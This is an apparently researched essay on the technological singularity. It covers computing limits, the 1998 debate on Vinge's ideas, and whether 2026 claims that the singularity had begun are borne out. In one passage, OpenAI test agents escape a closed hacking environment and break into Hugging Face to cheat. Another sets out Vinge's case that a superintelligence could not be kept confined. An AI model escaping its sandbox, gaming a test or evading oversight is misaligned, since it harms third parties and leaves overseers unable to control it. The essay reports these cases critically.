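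### Adding up the room for growth

In a research note it describes as rough, Forethought combines several of these limits into one estimate of how far AI could progress. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | Training becomes far more efficient than human learning |
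| Chip technology | 10^6 | Chips approach Landauer's limit without reversible computing |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 | AI takes 10 to 30 per cent of a supply 3,000 times today's |
| Chip production, using all of the Sun's output | A further 10^9 | Solar collectors in space capture all of its light |

Multiplying these together gives a factor of 10^32, or about 106 doublings. The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, 100,000 times as many as human learning takes, and then added further gains from better data and algorithms. If leading models take about 10^26, as Ostrovsky reports, the same method gives about 10^9 for software instead of 10^12. The energy figure is extreme, since a 3,000-fold increase would require about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

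Even much more cautious assumptions leave room for effective compute to grow by a factor of ten million, through a hundredfold improvement in chips, a hundredfold increase in their number and a thousandfold improvement in software. No law of physics relates computation to intelligence, so this figure doesn't show how much more capable AI would become.

### Do limits mean there would be no singularity?

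Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later studied the brain, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there are physical limits to how big and fast computers can be, so self-improving machines would end up where computing was going anyway. "There would be no singularity," he concluded. Whether this follows depends on which of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity" he had in mind.

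| Meaning | Do physical limits rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Only if the acceleration has to last forever |
| B. Self-improving technology | No, the loop can run until it reaches a ceiling |
| C. Intelligence explosion | No, unless the ceiling is close to where the explosion starts |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | No, since it needs minds above the human level but not unlimited ones |
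| E. Prediction horizon | No, but they contradict the claim that nothing at all is predictable |
| F. Phase transition | No, a new form of organisation needs no infinite growth |
| G. Complexity disaster | No, and reaching a limit could bring on the crisis |
| H. Inflexion point | No, this meaning requires a ceiling |
| I. Infinite progress | Yes, for physical quantities such as speed and memory |

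Hawkins's objection refutes the idea of infinite progress, which almost nobody defends. It also counts somewhat against an intelligence explosion, because practical limits could stop one early. To make that case, he would have to show that those limits are low, but the physical limits on computing are extremely high.

If Landauer was right, a superintelligence will also have to dissipate a minimum amount of energy as heat for every bit it erases, and people can predict this without knowing anything about its plans. This refutes the idea of an absolute prediction horizon, though nearly everything people would want to know about such a mind would remain unpredictable.

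Much of the dispute is about speed, though Hawkins also said of self-improving machines that "we'd just get there a bit faster". A hundred doublings take 170 years at one every 1.7 years, but 17 years at ten times that pace. The end point may also differ, because an intelligence explosion could, as Ord points out, stall at a level that depends on the limitations of the AI that started it.

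## What would a singularity imply about the world after it, and what does it leave open?

Physical law limits what a superintelligence could do but leaves open what it would choose to do. Vinge first met this problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and he wanted to write a sequel about the first amplified human. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying something similar and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that forecasters would run into the same "opaque wall".

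### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The best argument that people can't predict the world after a singularity comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they could not have known all its moves in advance. If the same is true of science, business and politics, nobody could predict in detail what a mind better than people at all three would do.

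The strong prediction horizon claim, that nothing could be predicted, doesn't follow, because an outcome can be much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player facing Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can't tell which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same chances. At every turn you have the same expectations about each program's next move, yet you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you probably overlooked something good about it, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

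Deep Blue's victory is easy to predict because everyone knows that it is trying to win and that its opponent is much weaker. Nobody could be sure which of two equally strong programs would win, and a superintelligence might also have equally capable rivals. Its goal might be unknown too, but we could still predict something about its behaviour, because some means are useful for many different ends. Similarly, engineers who found an alien machine could recognise its power cables without knowing what the power was for.

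### The 1998 exchange

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' email list.

Vinge compared people in a posthuman world to goldfish in ours. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and already have sciences of mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued that a person with enough time and memory could follow any reasoning, much as a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one.

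Sullivan may be right in principle, but that wouldn't help a forecaster much. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to follow one second of its search.

Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals and drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but its instinct to avoid large animals also protects it from them. Lice and cockroaches live off people successfully. People might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter to their survival. But butterflies inherited their instincts from ancestors that lived among large animals for millions of years, and people have no such experience of superhuman minds. Avoiding people also doesn't help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs up its meadow.

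Other contributors looked for constraints that would apply to any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to physical law and to mathematical proofs that some computing problems have no fast solution on an ordinary computer. He was much less sure that anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected competition to make behaviour more predictable, since agents that compete for resources have to use them efficiently. Selection has a similar effect. If minds copy themselves and the copies inherit their traits, the kinds that spread fastest will eventually outnumber the others. Yudkowsky, who then sided with Vinge, questioned whether these conditions would hold. There might be only one agent, or no conflict between the agents' goals, or no shortage of resources. A single mind in control of everything could also stop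 selection.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. This assumes it would want more territory, which is likely for many goals but not all. In reply to Nielsen, Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but he defended only a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

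The debate leaves intact the milder claim that there is little basis for detailed forecasts of the laws, products or daily life of a world run by superhuman minds. But forecasts based on physics or mathematics should be as reliable as they are now, and forecasts based on competition should hold if there are real competitors.

Bostrom pointed out that if the future after a singularity were absolutely unknowable, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a better version of it, because nobody could know what any action would do. People who hold this strong claim also can't consistently promise that the singularity will be wonderful or warn that it will be terrible. Vinge himself thought that if the transition took years, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

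### Inevitability

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This explains well why a country would be reluctant to stop alone, but it doesn't show that countries couldn't agree to stop together and check that the others had. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even now only nine do. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because one builder would be enough to start a singularity.

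Competition also can't make superhuman minds possible, which is why Vinge's sentence begins with "if". When he ranked the possible futures in the 1998 discussion, he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very sudden takeoff. He thought engineers might never learn to manage extremely complex software, so a program's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He suggested watching how people built their largest systems. If they kept to ordinary software engineering, he would bet on this disappointing future, but a shift to less predictable, more biological methods would point towards the singularity. Engineers have since made that shift, and now train neural networks to do things that nobody knows how to program by hand.

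Kurzweil's case for inevitability depends less on rivalry than on the law of accelerating returns. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treats this law as proof that the singularity must come. But a trend continues only while people keep funding it and working on it, so it can't prove that they will.

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier objects that this whole way of thinking shares "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. RSA's *Jaron Lanier admirable apostate of the digital revolution* (2010) reports his view that people can still choose kinder designs for the internet. The comparison with ideologies doesn't refute Vinge's argument from competition, but Lanier is right that people make the decisions that produce technology. Vinge partly agreed, comparing the singularity to an avalanche that people could still influence because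 they would start it, though he admitted they might not know which way to push.

### Good and bad outcomes

Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile is a separate assumption, because nothing else in his argument guarantees it. A machine might be able to design better machines whether or not it cared about people.

Vinge thought that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequences, which included human extinction. He doubted that anyone could keep a machine more intelligent than people locked up. If it thought a million times as fast as its guards, every minute they spent thinking would give it nearly two years to plan. It would also have at least one way to influence people, because they would want answers from it. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, and that competition would then favour machines without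 such rules.

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued the opposite, that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He acknowledged that this assumes there are moral truths to discover, and that he could be fatally wrong if there aren't. He has since become one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In the same exchange, Bostrom gave a simple counterexample, a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into park benches. It would be very good at making benches, and its intelligence would give it no reason to stop.

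AI companies don't rely on intelligence alone to produce good behaviour. Fortune quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a document that encourages the company's model Claude to think of itself as an ethical person. In the same article, OpenAI's Sam Altman says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved this problem well enough, and asks "aligned to whose values?" The concept of a singularity leaves open both whose values AI should be aligned to and whether the training will work.

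### Machine consciousness

Vinge's 1993 essay describes computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent. Other definitions leave consciousness out. Chalmers, replying to critics of his 2010 paper, defines a singularity by intelligence alone, so a system could be superintelligent in his sense without having any experiences.

Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if either Roger Penrose or John Searle was right about machine minds. This is fair in the case of Penrose, who argued that mathematicians can see truths that no program could establish, which would limit what computers can do. Searle's argument, however, is about understanding. He imagined a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. If Searle was right, a computer might understand nothing, but it could still answer questions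 well enough to design its successor.

In 1998 Vinge described a superhuman mind whose self-aware part would be no deeper than a person's. Its extra ability would come from unconscious processes that gave it extraordinarily good intuitions.

People can agree that an intelligence explosion is coming and still disagree about whether machines are conscious. According to Fortune, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to take AI consciousness seriously relatively soon, while Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says flatly that AIs are not conscious. Whether machines are conscious would greatly affect how good a world full of them would be. On Edge, Kurzweil agrees with Lanier that subjective experience exists and is important, though they disagree about most things.

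### Merging with machines

The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls the merging of human and artificial intelligence Kurzweil's "signature idea". Merging isn't part of Good's argument, in which the machines don't need a human partner, and Vinge saw it as only one of several routes to superhuman intelligence.

It is also unclear how much of a person a merger would preserve. Kurzweil expects the machine part of the mind to eventually dominate. If that part made the mind a billion times as intelligent, as he forecasts for 2045, the biological brain would contribute about a billionth of that intelligence. He would still call the result human, because he defines humans as the species that extends its own limits. The philosopher Susan Schneider, also quoted in Fortune, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you."

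Vinge saw a related problem with living forever. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing might have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

Merging with machines would not necessarily be safer. Vinge had hoped it would be, but he worried that people with amplified intelligence would form a "rather sinister elite". He pointed out that human brains evolved in deadly competition, and suggested that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

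### Dates

Of the three schools' theses, only the strong form of accelerating change implies that anyone can predict when the singularity will happen. Good's date was wrong, but his reasoning about what an ultraintelligent machine would do once built didn't depend on it. The prediction horizon likewise begins whenever superhuman minds arrive. In 1998 Yudkowsky had T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005", but he described 2005 as a target date, not a prediction.

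In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, Lanier argues that believing the singularity will come soon is dangerous, because people who expect it may stop designing technology to serve people and start preparing for the singularity instead. He allows that something like it might be true over thousands or millions of years.

### The comparison with religion

Lanier compares the singularity to the Rapture, the belief among some American evangelicals that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Gray finds echoes of apocalyptic myth in Kurzweil's writing, along with the old idea of the mind as a spark trapped in a mortal body. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that popular writers on AI reject God but borrow Jewish and Christian themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority.

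Some participants noticed the resemblance themselves. In 1998 the novelist David Brin wrote that he believed in a coming singularity partly because the alternative was too awful to accept. Vinge suspected that he had been drawn to the subject by a hope that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge was strongly tempted to agree, but he noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims about themselves, whether or not the claims were true.

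All this may help explain why people believe in a singularity, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true. Whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. Gray likewise writes that the affinities with religion "do not invalidate" Kurzweil's arguments. But those affinities are a reason to check the evidence directly and give less weight to how many people believe in a singularity or how enthusiastic they are.

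Lanier adds that neither the Rapture nor the singularity can "be verified by the living". This is true only of versions of the singularity in which everyone dies or moves into a computer. Most versions predict things that living people could observe, such as machines that outperform them at research or an economy that doubles within months.

The comparison is a stronger objection to some of the claims that Kurzweil adds. He writes that the purpose of the universe is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge, and that evolution moves towards something like God. A chart of computing prices could not support either claim. Gray replies that natural selection has no purpose, and that calling an increase in order "progress" is a value judgement.

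Gray remains agnostic about whether the technology will work and asks why anyone should want it. He argues that love, courage and the pleasures of ordinary life depend on people being separate from one another, so a merged planetary mind would lose them. His objection is to one possible future, and it would still apply if every forecast of the technology came true.

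## Has the singularity begun, as some AI leaders said in 2026?

In 2026 several heads of technology companies said the singularity had already begun. Most didn't define the word, and those who explained it meant different things, so anyone testing the claim has to test each meaning separately.

### Who said what

Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). He repeated the claim on X in July, replying to a post about recent AI advances. He did not say what he meant in either remark as quoted.

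One event in that post was a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given AI agents hacking tests in a closed environment, and the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't say that in the remarks it quotes. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the remark to his June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a gradual change in which each new AI ability soon becomes routine. On that view, people could be living through the singularity while daily life still seemed normal, but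 the definition is so broad that almost any new ability confirms it.

In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was a jump in new businesses among Stripe's customers.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the most explicit. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, he described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". The published text, Clark (2026), *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes Vinge in support, but the quoted sentence is about progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence.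 Clark's definition includes the rapid progress but omits the superhuman minds, which Vinge called the essence of the matter.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. He said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity itself is still ahead.

All these speakers have money at stake. Musk, Altman, Clark and Hassabis help run companies that sell AI, and investors pay more for a company at the centre of a historic change. Stripe earns fees when new businesses take payments. Altman used the same podcast to call the visions of unnamed rivals "quite terrifying". Clark openly described himself as both a narrator of events and one of the people causing them. None of this makes the claims false, but it is a good reason to judge them by the evidence and give little weight to the speakers' confidence.

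Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is stricter than some definitions, since Good's argument requires machines to design better machines but not to choose their own goals. Still, he is right that the breach was a failure of control and not evidence of runaway improvement.

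### Is science moving faster?

The best evidence for Clark's claim comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a smooth outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down in a finite time. Li and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, described the problem as apparently settled. The proof doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force.

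OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, which fall into 372 families of related results. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as Scott Aaronson describes in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). Many of the manuscripts, though not all, came with formal versions that a computer can check. The maintainers withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, leaving 719.

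So research output in one field jumped within weeks, but according to Kahn, mathematicians will need months and perhaps years to understand the proofs. Mathematics is also about the most favourable case for such a jump, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often confirm the answer.

Clark also made the broader claim that science as a whole will speed up. His other examples are viruses designed with AI, clinical trials of drugs that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. These show AI taking part in research, but they don't measure how fast a field is moving. Evidence that medicine had sped up, for instance, would be a rise in the number of effective drugs reaching patients each year, and a drug that entered trials in 2026 will usually take several years to reach them. Clark's wording about science was more cautious than his headline, describing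 "the first signs" that AI may be capable of work at the frontier.

### How much AI research does AI do?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, makes the most detailed public case that AI could set off an intelligence explosion. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

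Two of its figures come from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

The first figure is better known but less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean Anthropic's models improve eight times as fast, because code is only one of several inputs and was probably never the scarcest.

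The second figure is closer to what matters. If it means that AI now does 26 per cent of the work people used to do, and people still do the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast as before (1/0.74). AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, so the real gain could be larger. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is more striking than the level, although Anthropic defined the measure itself and five months is a short record.

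By mid-August, the comparable figure at OpenAI was 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every workday of its human staff. Li and colleagues caution that running time is not the same as effective research, and that OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period.

Staff of METR, the outside organisation behind the "time horizon" measure, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

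The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. A modest speed-up due to AI looks likely, and a doubling is plausible.

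Neither would amount to an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress and then stop increasing it. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close. Clark signed that paper less than three weeks before telling the IMF that the singularity had begun. The two positions are consistent only because his lecture was about faster science rather than self-sustaining improvement.

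Estimates of how much stronger the loop must be to sustain itself vary widely. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that it would have to be five to ten times stronger (Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it already has a little over half the strength it needs. Both calculations predate the assessment in which METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

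### Is the economy speeding up?

Stripe's data are the main economic evidence for a singularity in 2026. According to Kahn, the number of companies founded through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled. New sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year, the largest jump in the company's history. The median 2026 customer was also earning 50 per cent more than the median 2025 customer had at the same stage.

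These are large changes, but they describe new companies that chose Stripe, some of which might otherwise have used a competitor. Many are probably very small, since a Nasdaq analysis of US Census data found that one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. If new firms produced 1 per cent of a country's output, doubling their number would cause a one-time rise in output of 1 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

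The economist William Nordhaus proposed stricter tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in under four years. His tests depend on whether information technology can replace other things. Food, for example, can't replace other goods, and people don't want unlimited amounts of it. As farms became far more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food, so farming's progress mattered less to overall growth. If computers can replace workers and other goods, the fast-improving part of the economy will instead make up a growing share of the total, and overall growth will rise towards that part's rate.

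| What Nordhaus examined | What would point to a singularity | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | A growing share goes to information goods as they get cheaper | No |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | No |
| Income | The share going to owners of capital rises | Yes, slowly |
| Capital compared with output | The ratio rises faster and faster | No |
| Prices of capital goods | They fall faster and faster | No |
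| Kind of capital | Computers and software make up a growing share | Yes |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | No |

Extrapolating the two tests that came out positive, Nordhaus put the singularity roughly a century away.

Figures for 2025, the latest complete year, mostly fit the same pattern. American workers' share of business income fell to its lowest since records began in 1947, and companies spent heavily on computers and data centres. His two positive tests therefore look stronger. But American labour productivity grew 2 to 3 per cent, which is ordinary by post-war standards, and hourly pay rose only about 1 per cent after inflation. World output grew a little over 3 per cent.

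The Collisons date the singularity to January 2026, and complete national figures for that year will not appear until 2027. Those figures may yet show a moderate rise in productivity, but no major economy is growing at close to 20 per cent a year.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge also wrote in his 1993 essay that a levelling of hardware performance in the early 2000s would be the sign that no singularity was coming.

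The hardware slowdown that Vinge said might come in the early 2000s didn't happen, or at least not in the form he described. Clock speeds stalled in those years, but computation per dollar kept improving. Engineers have also begun to automate chip design, the step Vinge thought they might be unable to automate, and Chan and colleagues cite AI that already helps to lay out chips. This removes one reason for thinking that the singularity will never come. It doesn't show that the singularity has come, because hardware would also have kept improving if superhuman minds were still decades away.

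The essay also lists signs that the singularity is approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace. Software development in 2026 fits the first sign fairly well, and Altman's "gentle" singularity resembles the second.

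Vinge meant these as symptoms of the years before the event. He thought the event itself would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far, and he wrote of being in the "Posthuman era" within a month or two, or even a day or two. If the singularity began on 1 January 2026, it has been under way for eleven months, and people still run the companies, the laboratories and the IMF. By Vinge's standard, it either hasn't arrived or is taking the slower form he later called a soft takeoff.

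### How long would it take to tell?

Acceleration might have begun without anyone being able to prove it yet. Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would have to wait for proof. In their model, progress comes as separate ideas, each of which multiplies AI capability by the same amount. The average gap between ideas stays constant if growth is a steady exponential, and shrinks a little with each idea if growth is accelerating. Because individual gaps vary at random, the first few provide very little evidence of which kind of growth is happening.

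The model assumes an ideally informed observer. She sees each idea as it arrives, knows the normal rate of ideas, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. She waits until she can decide whether it exists with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. For illustration, Li and colleagues use the central estimates from Chan and colleagues, which assume that AI already does all the research and that capability at first doubles about every 4.5 months.

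| Gain from each idea | Ideas she must see | Average wait | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 or 9 days |

An observer can detect acceleration sooner when progress comes from many small ideas. The evidence grows with roughly the cube of the number of ideas. Later gaps between ideas shrink the most, so each gap provides more evidence than those before it. If progress depends on a few big breakthroughs, the observer becomes sure of the acceleration only when hardly any time is left to act.

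If this acceleration started on 1 January 2026, even the ideal observer could usually be confident of it by early December only if progress came in steps of less than about 10 per cent. Real observers would find it much harder to detect, because they see papers and product releases instead of ideas and don't know the normal rate. By Li and colleagues' unproved estimate, not knowing that rate would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60 per cent. AI also does only part of the research so far, so any acceleration would be weaker than in the model and harder to spot.

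METR's comparison is easier because it is between two averages, the pace before October 2025 and the pace since. It can detect a doubling of speed within a year, but it can't yet distinguish a one-time increase from the start of a continuing one.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. The experts start with different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not change either side's view.

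### What forecasters expect

Forecasters expect heavily automated AI research soon, but they disagree about what will follow it. Pachocki has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen (2026). In May 2026, five months before saying that the singularity had begun, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research would need no people by the end of 2028. He therefore thought this part of the singularity was probably still to come. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will handle months-long research projects by mid-2028.

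The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has one of the shortest timelines. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could choose to stop. The researcher Ege Erdil is at the other end of the range. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

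Naam expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike even without one.

A 20 per cent chance within about two years is high for an event of this size, and it comes from one of the sceptics. The disagreement is mostly about strength and timing, which would remain uncertain even if an explosion were guaranteed. Li and colleagues took a published range for the returns to research and looked only at the cases where the feedback loop runs away. In half of them the model reached infinity within about 17 months of full automation, but in 7 per cent it took more than ten years.

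Companies could also change the dates on purpose. Pachocki proposed that each laboratory commit to capability limits and cross them only once it can better understand and monitor its AI. Kaplan wrote in response in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

### The verdict for each meaning

The table compares the nine meanings that Sandberg collected with the evidence up to early December 2026. Clark's faster science and the Collisons' business boom fit meaning A. ABC News' reading of Altman fits B or C, depending on how strong the self-improvement has to be.

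| Meaning | Does the evidence meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | In part | AI, software and mathematics have sped up, but national output and productivity had not by the end of 2025 |
| B. Self-improving technology | Yes | AI does a growing share of AI research, though computers helped to design better computers long before 2026 |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Not yet | AI speeds up AI research, but probably not enough for the loop to sustain itself |
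| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Not yet | Public AI systems surpass people at many intellectual tasks, but not at nearly all of them |
| E. Prediction horizon | No | Forecasters disagree by a decade or more, but they still make forecasts that events can test |
| F. Phase transition | Too early to tell | More one-person firms are at most a hint of a new form of organisation |
| G. Complexity disaster | No | No crisis has changed the course of growth |
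| H. Inflexion point | No | AI progress appears to have sped up over the past year, not slowed |
| I. Infinite progress | No | Every measured quantity is finite, and physics rules out infinite speed or memory |
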